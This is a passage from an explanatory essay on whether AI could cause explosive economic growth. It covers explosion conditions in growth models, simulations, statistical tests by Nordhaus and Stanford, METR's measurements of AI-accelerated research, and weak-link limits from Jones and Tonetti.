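Dividing by 1 − V (0.247 before rounding) gives AI labour growth of 548% a year. A tenth of that, 55 percentage points, adds directly to output growth. General technology improves by 19% a year, which adds 31 points once capital has caught up, and people working in the output sector add 0.9. Output therefore grows by about 87% a year and doubles every ten months.

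If human labour grows by 1% a year everywhere, the contribution c falls from 135% to 6.8%, AI labour grows by 27%, and output grows by about 5.6% a year. Automation and the condition value are unchanged, but growth falls from far above the 30% standard to about the rate of a fairly successful developing country.

The next table repeats the calculation for other automated shares.

| Automated share, all sectors | Condition value | Output growth, human labour growing 1% everywhere | Output growth, human labour growing at the paper's rates |
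|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 0.38 | 2.3% | 21% |
| 8% | 0.60 | 3.6% | 46% |
| 10% | 0.75 | 5.6% | 87% |
| 12% | 0.90 | 14% | 256% |

The condition value therefore does not measure the size of an acceleration, and an economy closer to the threshold can grow more slowly than one further away. An economy with 12% of tasks automated and slow growth in human labour is close to the threshold and grows by 14%, while one with 5% automated and human labour growing at the pace of today's hiring boom is far from it and grows by 21%.

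With the paper's rates for human labour, automating a little over 1% of tasks would be enough to double growth, so 8% is not a special threshold for doubling either.

The growth rates in the right-hand column depend on human research effort in software growing by 110% a year, which cannot continue for long. Starting from 10,000 people, the workforce would exceed the world's population within two decades. If its growth slowed to 1% a year and nothing else changed, the 87% in the example would fall to about 26%. The column therefore shows the rates that the economy heads towards while the hiring lasts, which is a temporary surge in the terms of the previous section.

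Below the threshold, long-run growth still depends entirely on growth in human labour. AI multiplies that growth, by a very large factor if V is close to 1. But if human labour stopped growing, c would be zero and the growth rate would fade towards zero, whatever the condition value. Output would keep rising, but ever more slowly. Above the threshold, growth can continue without an increase in human labour.

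### The simulations

The condition determines whether an economy explodes, but not when. To estimate dates, Davidson and colleagues simulate the model, starting from recent trends in AI progress. With 10% of tasks automated in every sector, output eventually doubles about once a year but never becomes infinite, which roughly agrees with the calculation above. With 15% automated, output becomes infinite after about 16 years, and with 20% after about 9. (The paper's text swaps these two dates, but the figure caption has them in the right order.) In the simulation that has attracted the most attention, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and the explosion comes within six years.

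The six-year result depends on combining feedback loops. Fully automated software research contributes 1 to the condition value, which puts the economy exactly at the threshold. The 5% automation elsewhere adds 0.33, of which 0.25 comes from hardware research. With this margin, the economy would still explode if r_S were as low as about 0.67. The estimate from computer chess meets this minimum, but the bottom of Tadepalli's range falls below it.

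Comparing condition values with dates gives an odd result.

| Automation | Condition value | Years to the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 15% everywhere | 1.13 | About 16 |
| 20% everywhere | 1.51 | About 9 |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | About 6 |

The economy in the last row explodes first, although its condition value is lower than that of the economy above it. The condition depends on λ and β only through their ratio, r, whereas the date depends on λ and β separately and on how fast each technology is improving at the start. For example, a technology that does all its own research, with r = 1.2 and initial growth of 100% a year, becomes infinite after six years if λ = 1 and β = 0.83. Halving both exponents leaves r at 1.2 but doubles the time to twelve years. Software is already improving much faster than chips or general technology, which brings the explosion forward on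 a path that relies on the software loop.

A calculation by Chan and colleagues shows how much can depend on r_S. They look at the software loop alone after full automation. Averaging estimates from three fields, they use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Software efficiency first takes 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. If the pattern continued forever, all the remaining doublings would take roughly two more months. With r_S equal to 1, as in the NBER paper, the same loop would only keep software improving at a constant rate. Chan and colleagues expect the pattern to end eventually, with r dropping below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits.

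An explosion can be slow near the threshold. Davidson and colleagues accept that output might take many decades to diverge. An economy slightly above the threshold could easily grow more slowly for a generation than one slightly below it where the number of researchers was rising quickly.

### What the condition holds fixed or leaves out

The list below includes the omissions listed in the 2025 slides and some others that are evident from the model's structure.

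- Automated shares stay constant, though better AI would presumably take over more tasks.
- Tasks combine by multiplication, so no task can hold back the rest.
- Land, energy and raw materials never run short.
- Research never runs out of data, or of computing power for experiments.
- Returns to research are the same at every level of technology, with no ceiling.
- Society invests fixed shares of output and devotes fixed shares of its labour to each kind of research.
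- No firm or household decides anything for its own gain.
- Expanding the capital stock quickly costs no more per unit than expanding it slowly.
- Factories and data centres start working as soon as someone pays for them.
- A discovery is in use everywhere at the moment of discovery.
- Producing things teaches nobody how to produce them better.

Depreciation does not appear in the condition either, and it does not need to. Machines wear out and AI chips go out of date within a few years, but having to replace capital constantly does not mean an economy needs stronger loops to explode.

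In an economy below the threshold, faster depreciation lowers the level of output but does not change its long-run growth rate. On a balanced path, the ratio of capital to yearly output is s/(g + δ), where s is the share of output invested, g is the growth rate and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. With s = 20% and g = 3%, capital is 2.5 times yearly output if 5% of it wears out each year, and about 1.5 times if 10% does. The economy with faster depreciation is poorer, but it also grows by 3% a year.

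For explosions the argument takes a little more mathematics, and it has an unusual history. Aghion and colleagues had published an example with two loops, in which capital helps to produce ideas and ideas help to produce capital. Their proof contained an error, which Philip Trammell noticed and repaired. In December 2025 Jones, one of the three economists behind the example, asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro for a cleaner proof and got one, which Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, then published. The trick is to replace capital and technology by suitable powers of themselves, k and a, which removes the diminishing returns within each equation:

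dk/dt = b₁ × a^n − d × k

da/dt = b₂ × k^m

Here b₁ and b₂ are positive constants, d is proportional to the depreciation rate, n measures how strongly ideas raise investment, and m measures how strongly capital raises research. The economy explodes if m × n, the strength of the full feedback loop, is above 1. With only one kind of technology, this condition is equivalent to V > 1.

Two extreme cases show why d drops out. With no depreciation, the system eventually behaves like da/dt = a^p with p = m(n + 1)/(m + 1), and p is above 1 exactly when m × n is. If capital instead wears out almost at once, k is always close to the level at which investment just replaces it, (b₁/d) × a^n. Putting this into the second equation gives da/dt proportional to a^(m × n), so the economy again explodes exactly when m × n is above 1. The 2025 slides derive the condition in this second way, by assuming that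 all capital wears out each period.

For the cases in between, Jones relies on the fact that depreciation grows in proportion to k while the feedback grows more than proportionally. That difference would not guarantee an explosion in every model. If dy/dt = y² − δ × y, an economy that starts with y below δ shrinks and never explodes. The economy in this model cannot get trapped like that because ideas do not wear out. Technology keeps improving even while capital is shrinking, so investment recovers and eventually exceeds depreciation, whatever its fixed rate. Faster depreciation leaves less capital at every date and can delay the explosion considerably.

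## What counts as being on track

Someone who says that an economy is on track for an explosion could be making any of three claims:

- The condition claim: the explosion condition holds already, at today's automated shares.
- The automation claim: automation is advancing fast enough to meet the condition and to keep meeting it.
- The growth claim: growth rates are already rising.

The automation claim is closest to what "on track" ordinarily means, since something can be on track before it happens. But growth is much easier to measure than automation, so people often use the growth claim to draw conclusions about the other two.

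### How the claims come apart

Under the previous section's estimates, an economy's growth explodes if AI can do a little over 13% of tasks in every sector. Suppose the share is 15% today but falls by half a percentage point a year because people keep inventing new tasks for human workers. The economy meets the condition now but will stop meeting it in three to four years. Suppose also that a one-off boom is ending, so growth is falling. Of the three claims, only the condition claim is true of this economy.

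Now suppose the share is only 5% but rises by one point a year, so that it crosses the threshold in a little over eight years. Growth may give no hint of this. Automating 5% of tasks raises long-run growth by about half, but if growth in the human workforce slows from 1% a year to 0.65%, the two effects cancel out. Here only the automation claim is true. (How fast automation must advance depends on weak links. Davidson and colleagues find that they do not prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough.)

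Finally, suppose the share stays at 5% permanently and companies start hiring researchers at the rates in the NBER paper. Growth climbs from 2.3% towards 21%, then falls back when the hiring slows, so the growth claim is true even though no explosion is coming.

If the condition continues to hold, growth must eventually rise, though this can take decades near the threshold.

### Why no finite record can settle the question

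In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out a singularity. The integral of 1/f(A) gives the time A needs to become infinite. The part of the integral up to the highest observed level of A is the time that has already passed, which is finite. Whether the total is finite therefore depends on the part above that level, where there are no observations and feedback could be stronger or weaker than it has been so far.

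Ord gives the example of an AI capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If growth keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the capability is proportional to e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It reaches about 1,300 times its starting level after a year and three trillion times after two, but it is finite at every date. Anyone used to power-law models would conclude from the same early figures that the capability was heading for a singularity.

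A power law can produce almost the same three figures. The right-hand column below shows a curve with dA/dt proportional to A^4.3, chosen to match the other column in months 1 and 3.

| Month | Growth rate rising by 10 points a month | Growth rate on a power law with a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 15% |
| 3 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 40% | infinite |

For the first three months, the only difference is five percentage points in month 2. Measurements of AI capability are rarely that precise.

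An obvious reply is that local evidence does count if one trusts the equation. In a power law, the exponent p is the same at every level, so a good estimate from any stretch of data applies to all of them. The explosion condition requires similar trust, since it assumes that returns to research stay constant. Ord partly agrees, and treats a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for a singularity.

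Ord gives an example in which the local exponent (the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when A rises by 1%) is always above 1, but there is never a singularity. Growth rises by ten percentage points a month, so the exponent after t months is 1 + 10/t². It is 3.5 in month 2, 2.1 in month 3 and 1.07 after a year. A researcher who measured 2.1 in month 3 and assumed a power law would predict a singularity about three months later. The falling exponent would be a sign that this prediction was unreliable, and Ord recommends tracking changes in the exponent as well as its level.

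The reply is much stronger if the question is only whether growth will keep rising while AI becomes ten or a hundred times more capable. The equation then has to hold only over that range, and recent data are a reasonable guide to it. But the data still have to show which side of the threshold the economy is on, and Tadepalli's range for the returns to software research, 0.45 to 2.52, includes values on both sides.

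### Nordhaus's tests

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) also looks for warning signs in official statistics, applying six tests derived from a growth model to the United States.

In the model's main example, computers and software become 10% more productive every year, the workforce is constant, and firms can replace labour with capital fairly easily. The elasticity of substitution is 1.25, so when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use 1.25% more of it relative to labour. Capital's share of income therefore keeps rising. Growth passes 20% a year, Nordhaus's definition of a singularity, at about the time capital receives 80% of all income.

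This is only a Type I path, on which output stays finite at every date, because production approaches A × K as capital's share approaches 100%. The model also has no research feedback loop, because technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of the economy. An explosion that began in software or chip research could be well advanced before it affected any of Nordhaus's indicators.

A 2015 version also tested whether the prices of investment goods were falling ever faster relative to wages. They were not, according to Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*. The table compares Nordhaus's results with those of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which updates the tests every month.

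| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rising | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rising | Yes, slowly | Strong evidence |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped, as it could go either way |
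| Computers and software a rising share of capital | Yes, slowly | Mild to strong evidence |
| Rapid productivity growth that official statistics miss | No | Dropped for now as too hard to measure |
| Investment goods getting cheaper ever faster (2015 only) | No | Not included |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Capital's share had been rising by about half a percentage point a year, and at that pace it would not reach 80% until around 2100. Hanson judged the model more harshly, counting four of its six predictions as rejected in *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias.

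The date of 2100 deserves little weight because it assumes that a linear trend will continue, which is the point in question. The failed productivity test is more informative, but only about the growth claim.

The Stanford researchers added indicators such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of twelve. In July 2026 they rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence" overall. Six indicators were mild or better, compared with the two or three expected by chance if nothing unusual were happening. Three of those six concern computers, software and research, and they overlap, so they are not fully independent evidence.

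The "strong" ratings are also weaker than they sound, because an indicator can earn one without speeding up. The researchers compare each indicator with simulations that are based on its behaviour up to 2019 but hold its trend flat from 2010, so a series that has climbed steadily since the 1990s can score "strong". This applies to capital's share of income, which the lab itself says is continuing its historical upward trend.

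### Automation of AI research

The clearest signs of acceleration in 2026 come from inside AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to help from AI.

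The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

If the doubling is real, it supports the growth claim for AI capability but not for output. It is also consistent with a bounded acceleration, because a one-off doubling of research effort speeds up progress only temporarily. An explosion requires the faster progress to produce enough extra research effort to keep the pace rising.

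In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research fully, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Progress sped up without faster growth in computing power, which suggests that a shortage of computing power for experiments is not yet holding research back, though it could later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was more alarmed, and wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That is mainly a forecast about automation, and even full automation would leave open whether returns to research were high enough for an explosion.

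A second set of measurements covers how well AI models choose experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for all. The study measured how much computing each model needed to match the best human expert on each problem. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

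By this measure, the efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. But when Jaffe and Sherburn scored the same models by their final results on the problems, they found a constant doubling time of 14.6 months. In this case, whether AI research skill is accelerating depends on which of these two sensible measures one uses.

METR's time horizons raise a similar problem. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled human. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons doubled every four months in METR's original data. It also reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially in the November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant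 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Exponential growth can be very fast, but its percentage rate does not rise. Ord adds that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system never failed at the kind of task in the test.

Those are mostly tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Epoch AI, a research institute, documents faster progress on several capability measures since 2024, but also warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is hard to check. So the automation claim is well supported for programming and experiments, but much less so for deciding what to investigate.

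### Productivity and the labour share

Output per hour worked in US businesses outside farming rose by 2.9% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026). Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, had argued in Fortune (2026) that productivity growth was reviving, partly because of AI. In July, the lab still rated productivity growth neutral on its own tracker.

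GSFM, an investment firm, offers a more mundane explanation for the rise in productivity. Employment barely grew in 2025 while output held up, so output per hour rose. Much of the recent growth in output came from investment in AI data centres, which takes little labour, so productivity can rise before anyone uses the data centres.

Even if AI explains the whole increase, growth of 2.9% is compatible with nearly every proposed growth path. On the path that starts at 2% and becomes infinite after 50 years, growth reaches 2.9% about 34 years before it becomes infinite. A one-time gain of 10% spread over a decade would produce about the same figure. The 2.9% is also for the United States, whereas the 30% standard applies to world output.

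A fall in labour's share of income seems to be a more direct sign of automation, but it is not conclusive. If machines take over tasks, income should move from workers to the owners of machines. However, labour's share was already falling in the United States before today's AI existed, and nobody fully understands why. Nordhaus noted that some of the fall may reflect housing or measurement errors. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) therefore goes too far in calling a falling labour share "the surefire marker" of the adoption of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

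The labour share also mostly reflects automation in the production of output, f_Y. In the explosion condition, a task automated in hardware research counts five times as much as one automated in output production. Research employs a small part of the workforce, so AI could take over most research work with hardly any effect on labour's share of national income. A stable labour share is therefore weak evidence against the automation claim.

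### Interest rates as a forecast

Interest rates reflect what investors expect, so in principle they could rise before growth does. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so it takes higher rates to persuade them to save. Fast growth should also make capital more profitable, which would push rates up further.

A small chance of fast growth raises real interest rates (rates after inflation) only a little. Suppose a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and everyone expects consumption to grow by 2% a year. If investors come to believe there is a 10% chance that it will instead grow by 20% a year for the next ten years, the ten-year real interest rate rises by about 0.9 percentage points. If they think the chance is 50%, it rises by 5.4 points.

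Even if growth in the fast case were infinite, a 10% chance of it would add only about 1.05 percentage points to interest rates. Lenders care little about money they would receive in a world where they are already very rich, and how rich hardly matters. So interest rates can show whether investors think very fast growth is likely, but not whether they expect an explosion or a bounded acceleration.

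In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated ten-year real interest rates as mild evidence of a transformation, describing them as elevated but not decisively outside the historical range. Government borrowing and the data-centre boom could also have raised them. On this evidence, investors as a group do not think explosive growth is likely within ten years, though they may well give it a chance of several per cent.

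AI companies' spending is another kind of market forecast. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes an economic model that estimates how much growth these companies must expect for their investment to make sense. In the model, average growth rises from 2% to 7%, which would be extraordinary for a rich country but is far below the 30% standard.

### What forecasters disagree about

Jones expects AI to have modest effects on growth for at least a decade or two, even though he accepts that it will keep improving very rapidly (*AI and Our Economic Future*, summarised in Conversable Economist 2026). An ordinary desktop computer now has about a hundred million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet US growth stayed at about 2% a year over that period. In one illustrative calculation, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and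 total output rises by only 19%. Spread over twenty years, that one-time increase would add about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth.

Jones and Mowshowitz can largely agree about the automation of AI research and still make very different forecasts for the economy. Jones's argument depends on how much the remaining human tasks hold back everything else.

Clancy and Besiroglu disagreed about something narrower. Their forecasts for a decade of tenfold growth are conditional on automated shares being close to 100%, and don't cover when or whether that will happen. A forecaster could agree with Besiroglu and still think that no explosion will come this century.

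### Why the automated share is hard to measure

The condition claim should be the simplest to check, since it needs only today's automated shares and the returns to research. But f could mean the share of tasks AI can do, the share it actually does, or the share of costs those tasks represent, and these numbers can be very different.

Estimates of actual AI use vary. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites one estimate that about 36% of people used generative AI in late 2025 and another that 13% of working-age adults use it every day. By mid-2025, 5.7% of work hours involved it. None of these figures measures f, because people are usually still working during the hours that involve AI, and a firm may leave a task to people for years after AI could have done it. The 13% daily-use figure is also unrelated to the 13% threshold.

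Costs are the natural way to weight tasks. In the model, f is the share of spending on effective labour that goes to AI, so a firm that spends $10 on AI for every $90 on wages has an f of 10%. But weighting by cost works only if firms buy much more of a task when it gets cheaper. Suppose AI takes over tasks that used to account for 10% of a firm's wage bill and does them at a hundredth of the cost. If the firm has no use for more of those tasks, AI's share of spending is then about 0.1%. Weighting tasks by their old wages would still give an f of 10%, but 0.1% is closer to the truth for the explosion condition, because even more AI labour would add almost nothing to what the firm produces.

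A measured speed-up is not enough to work out f, because the answer also depends on the ratio of AI labour to human labour. In the model, AI multiplies effective labour by that ratio raised to the power f. Suppose that AI has doubled effective labour in software research, roughly in line with METR's estimate. Then f must be about 30% if AI labour is ten times human labour, but about 10% if it is a thousand times. Nobody knows the ratio, because it depends on how many people one copy of a model is worth on the tasks it can do. If hardware research were automated to the same extent, the threshold would be 17%, which lies between those two values, so the speed-up alone would not show whether f had passed it.

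## Tasks that resist automation, fixed resources and ceilings on technology

In the explosion condition, tasks combine by multiplication, so enough AI labour on 13% of them can make up for any shortage of people on the other 87%. In much real work, strength in some tasks can't make up for weakness in others. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because its rubber seals, called O-rings, had turned brittle in the cold, and better engines or computers would not have saved it. The economist Michael Kremer named his O-ring theory after those seals. In that theory, the part that is hardest to replace, which economists call a weak link, limits the whole process. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) applies the theory to AI.

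### Why endless progress can give a finite gain

Nordhaus applied the elasticity of substitution to capital and labour, but it also applies to tasks. If the elasticity is σ (sigma), then when a task becomes 1% cheaper, firms use σ% more of it relative to other tasks. At σ = 1, the multiplication case, the extra use exactly offsets the lower price, so the task's share of spending stays the same. When σ is below 1, the task's share of spending falls as it gets cheaper, and further progress on it matters less and less.

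Suppose that some tasks account for a share s of all costs, and that new technology multiplies their output by x while nothing else changes. Total output then rises by a factor of

(s × x^(−(1−σ)/σ) + 1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 1/2 this simplifies to

1/(s/x + 1 − s)

The same arithmetic applies to a journey in which a third of the travel time is on a motorway. If that part becomes instantaneous, the journey takes two thirds as long as before, so the average speed rises by half. In the formula, s/x approaches zero as x grows, so the gain approaches 1/(1 − s).

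Jones (2026) uses this result in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the slides for a May talk, to estimate the value of infinite software. Software is about 2% of US output, so infinite software would make the country just 2% richer (1/0.98 ≈ 1.02). Spread over ten years, that would add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth.

If a third of all costs disappear, the gain is much larger, and output rises by half. If this takes ten years, growth is about four percentage points higher during that decade and then returns to its old rate, so the gain is a level effect.

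Both figures are for an elasticity σ of 1/2. For other values below 1, the maximum gain is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)), which is very sensitive to σ.

| Elasticity σ | 2% of costs become free | A third of costs become free | Half of costs become free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

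Jones uses more than one elasticity. The 19% gain from replacing all cognitive labour, discussed in the previous section, fits σ = 0.2. At that value, infinite software would add only half a per cent to output.

The formula also leaves displaced workers idle, because it holds the amount of work on all other tasks fixed. Suppose the third of costs that disappears is half of all wages, and everyone who earned those wages moves to the remaining human tasks and does them as well as the people already there. Labour on those tasks then doubles. At σ = 0.5, output doubles instead of rising by half, and at σ = 0.3 it rises by 48% instead of 19%. The gain is still finite, but retraining matters nearly as much as the automation.

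The evidence that σ is below 1 is fairly good. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) report that the share of US business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If tasks were easy to substitute, that share should have kept rising. The studies they cite also put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks, σ, should be no higher, because part of the substitution between capital and labour happens when firms automate tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their baseline. Nordhaus's main example uses 1.25, well above this range.

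### Weak links in past growth

Jones and Tonetti first ask how much automation has already contributed to growth. In their model, either capital or labour can do any task, and firms switch to machines when the two cost the same. The switch therefore adds nothing to productivity immediately, but it raises productivity later because machines improve much faster than people.

By one estimate, machines in US private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performed between 1950 and 2023. Machines accounted for 35% of income on average, and multiplying the two figures gives about 1.3 percentage points of productivity growth a year. Actual productivity growth was 1.2% a year, so everything else, including people getting better at their work, contributed about −0.1 percentage points.

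To estimate what automation added, they calculate what would have happened if firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never given them a new task. At least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, compared with the actual 42%, because better machines would have kept making the same tasks cheaper.

The weak point is the measurement of automation. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks that each industry needs and judge how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By its estimates, the automated share of private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, the lower bound on the machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the result would nearly disappear. The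 January draft attributed essentially all of productivity growth to automation, while Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, attributed around half of past growth to it.

The 81% covers all the tasks that machines have taken over since people threshed grain by hand, so it isn't comparable with the 13% threshold in the explosion condition. That threshold covers only the tasks that AI takes over from today's workers, and it comes from a model without weak links.

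### What Jones and Tonetti expect from AI

The second half of the paper bases a forecast on this history. Part of output funds research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines much more than people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. In one scenario, which Jones's slides call "Continuing the Past", machines everywhere keep improving at their historical pace in private business. In the other, "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

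In the May figures, growth in the first scenario rises from 2.0% to 2.3% by 2040, 2.6% by 2060 and 3.0% by 2080. In the second scenario, growth jumps to 4.7% at the start of the simulation, then reaches 7.3% by 2030 and 13% by 2040. By then, income per person is 3.2 times what it would have been with 2% growth.

The numbers have moved as the authors revised the paper.

| Version | Continuing the past: income above trend in 2040 | Continuing the past: income above trend in 2060 | Moore's law everywhere: growth in 2040 |
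|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4% | 19% | – |
| March 2026 | 3% | 13% | 9.6% |
| May 2026 | 4% | 15% | 13.0% |

The slow scenario's projections are stable, at least for the next few decades. The fast scenario's are much less stable, with projected income in 2050 rising from 7.4 to 23.5 times the old trend between March and May.

Each scenario has three possible endings, depending on whether machines eventually take over every task, never take over the last 3%, or get ever closer to 100% without reaching it. Growth explodes if they take over every task, but if people keep the last 3%, it eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. But in the March version of the slow scenario, these paths are indistinguishable until about 2100. An economy heading for an explosion would show 0.3 points of extra growth by 2040, which is well within the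 normal variation between decades.

In the fast scenario, the acceleration is visible immediately, and with full automation income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. But the simulation starts in 2020, and US output per person has since grown by much less than the simulated 4.7% a year, so these dates make sense only if the starting year is moved later.

Jones and Tonetti also derive a counterpart to the condition value for the ending in which automation approaches 100%. They call it Φ (phi):

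Φ = r × [h + m × s/(1 − s)]

Here r is again the returns to research, which they set at one third, and s is now capital's long-run share of income, a little over 36%. A 1% increase in ideas makes people h% better at their tasks and machines m% better at theirs. They set h at 0.5 in both scenarios, and m at 4.1 in the slow scenario and 10 in the fast one, so Φ is 0.95 in the slow scenario and 2.06 in the fast one. As with the condition value, growth explodes if Φ is above 1.

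At 0.95, growth eventually settles at 19% a year, given population growth of 1%. This is a very high rate for a scenario meant to continue the past, but the economy takes centuries to get near it. The value is also close to the explosion threshold of 1. In the January draft, the same scenario was above the threshold, and two months of data revisions moved it below. The calibration is therefore little evidence on whether growth would explode or stay bounded in the very long run. It is much better evidence that growth would be slow over the next few decades if automation continued at its old pace.

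### How fast automation must advance

Davidson and colleagues' condition leaves out weak links, which they address by adding a requirement on the speed of automation. They find that when σ is below 1, an explosion still occurs if the share of tasks that AI cannot do shrinks at a rate of at least 1 − σ times the growth of AI labour relative to human labour.

The reason is easiest to see once AI labour is so plentiful that the automated tasks no longer hold anything back. Effective labour then depends only on the number of people, L, and the automated share, f:

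E = L × (1/(1 − f))^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 1/2, halving the number of human tasks makes effective labour four times as large. It doubles once because half the weak links are gone, and again because twice as many people can work on each of those that remain. In general, if human labour grows at rate n and the non-automated share shrinks at rate x, effective labour grows at

n + x/(1 − σ)

According to Davidson and colleagues, x must be at least (1 − σ) × (g_Z − n) for this to keep up with AI labour, which grows at g_Z. At σ = 0.3, each time AI labour per person rises tenfold, AI must take over 80% of the tasks people still do.

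Effective labour doesn't have to keep up completely, though. Suppose automation advances at only a fraction q of the required speed. Substituting this into the last formula gives effective labour growth of

(1 − q) × n + q × g_Z

which is exactly what the multiplication model gives with a constant automated share of q. The 13% threshold therefore returns as a requirement on speed. If all sectors automate at the same pace, an explosion needs a little over 13% of the speed in the paper's requirement. Each tenfold rise in AI labour per person then has to relieve people of about 19% of their remaining tasks, not 80%.

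At recent rates of progress in software and chips, a tenfold rise takes about a year and a half, so automation would have to remove about 13% of the remaining human tasks every year. Jones and Tonetti's historical figures are 1.7% a year for private business and 4.2% for the computer industry. Weak links therefore do not rule out an explosion, but an explosion would require automation several times faster than any in the historical data.

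On an explosive path, AI labour grows at an ever faster rate, so AI must also take over the remaining human tasks at an ever faster rate. If the rate of automation stays constant, however high, effective labour grows at a constant rate and the acceleration is bounded.

Tasks that AI never learns to do also prevent an explosion, for the same reason. If a share u of tasks always needs people, effective labour can never exceed L × (1/u)^(1/(1−σ)). With u = 5% and σ = 0.3, the limit is 72 times what people could do without AI. With u = 1%, it is about 720 times. Near the limit, more AI adds almost nothing, and effective labour can grow only as fast as the number of people. The same limit applies to research, so technological progress slows too.

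These limits are high enough for a very large acceleration. A 72-fold rise in output is about 16 years of growth at 30%.

It also matters which sectors the permanent human tasks are in. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may continue for decades to help confused patients with dementia through the night, rewire renovated buildings, run kindergartens, negotiate delicate deals and play professional sport. In their model, all of these tasks hold back research, because research uses the same output as everything else. In Davidson and colleagues' model, each sector has its own automated share, so a shortage of kindergarten teachers does not directly slow chip design. If the tasks that resist automation are mostly things people want for their own sake, the production of chips, robots and research could keep accelerating. Measured output might still grow slowly as spending shifted towards the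 tasks that had not become cheap, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

### Is the assumed automation too slow?

Much of the criticism of Jones and Tonetti accepts their mechanism but disputes the speed. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the paper's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor argues that machines crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when they began to learn skills that carry over from one task to another, and that the paper's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to reflect this. The post also predicts that general-purpose robots will match people at ordinary work by around 2030. After that, weak links such as energy would still limit growth, but the slow improvement of human labour would no longer matter much.

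The argument about the data is sound, because a trend fitted to tractors, typists and spot-welding robots can't contain much information about machines that learn new tasks without being redesigned. The argument about robots is weaker, because it extends the rapid progress in METR's time horizons from software to physical work and treats the remaining problems in robotics as fairly ordinary engineering. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than twenty years after teams competed in the 2005 driverless race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

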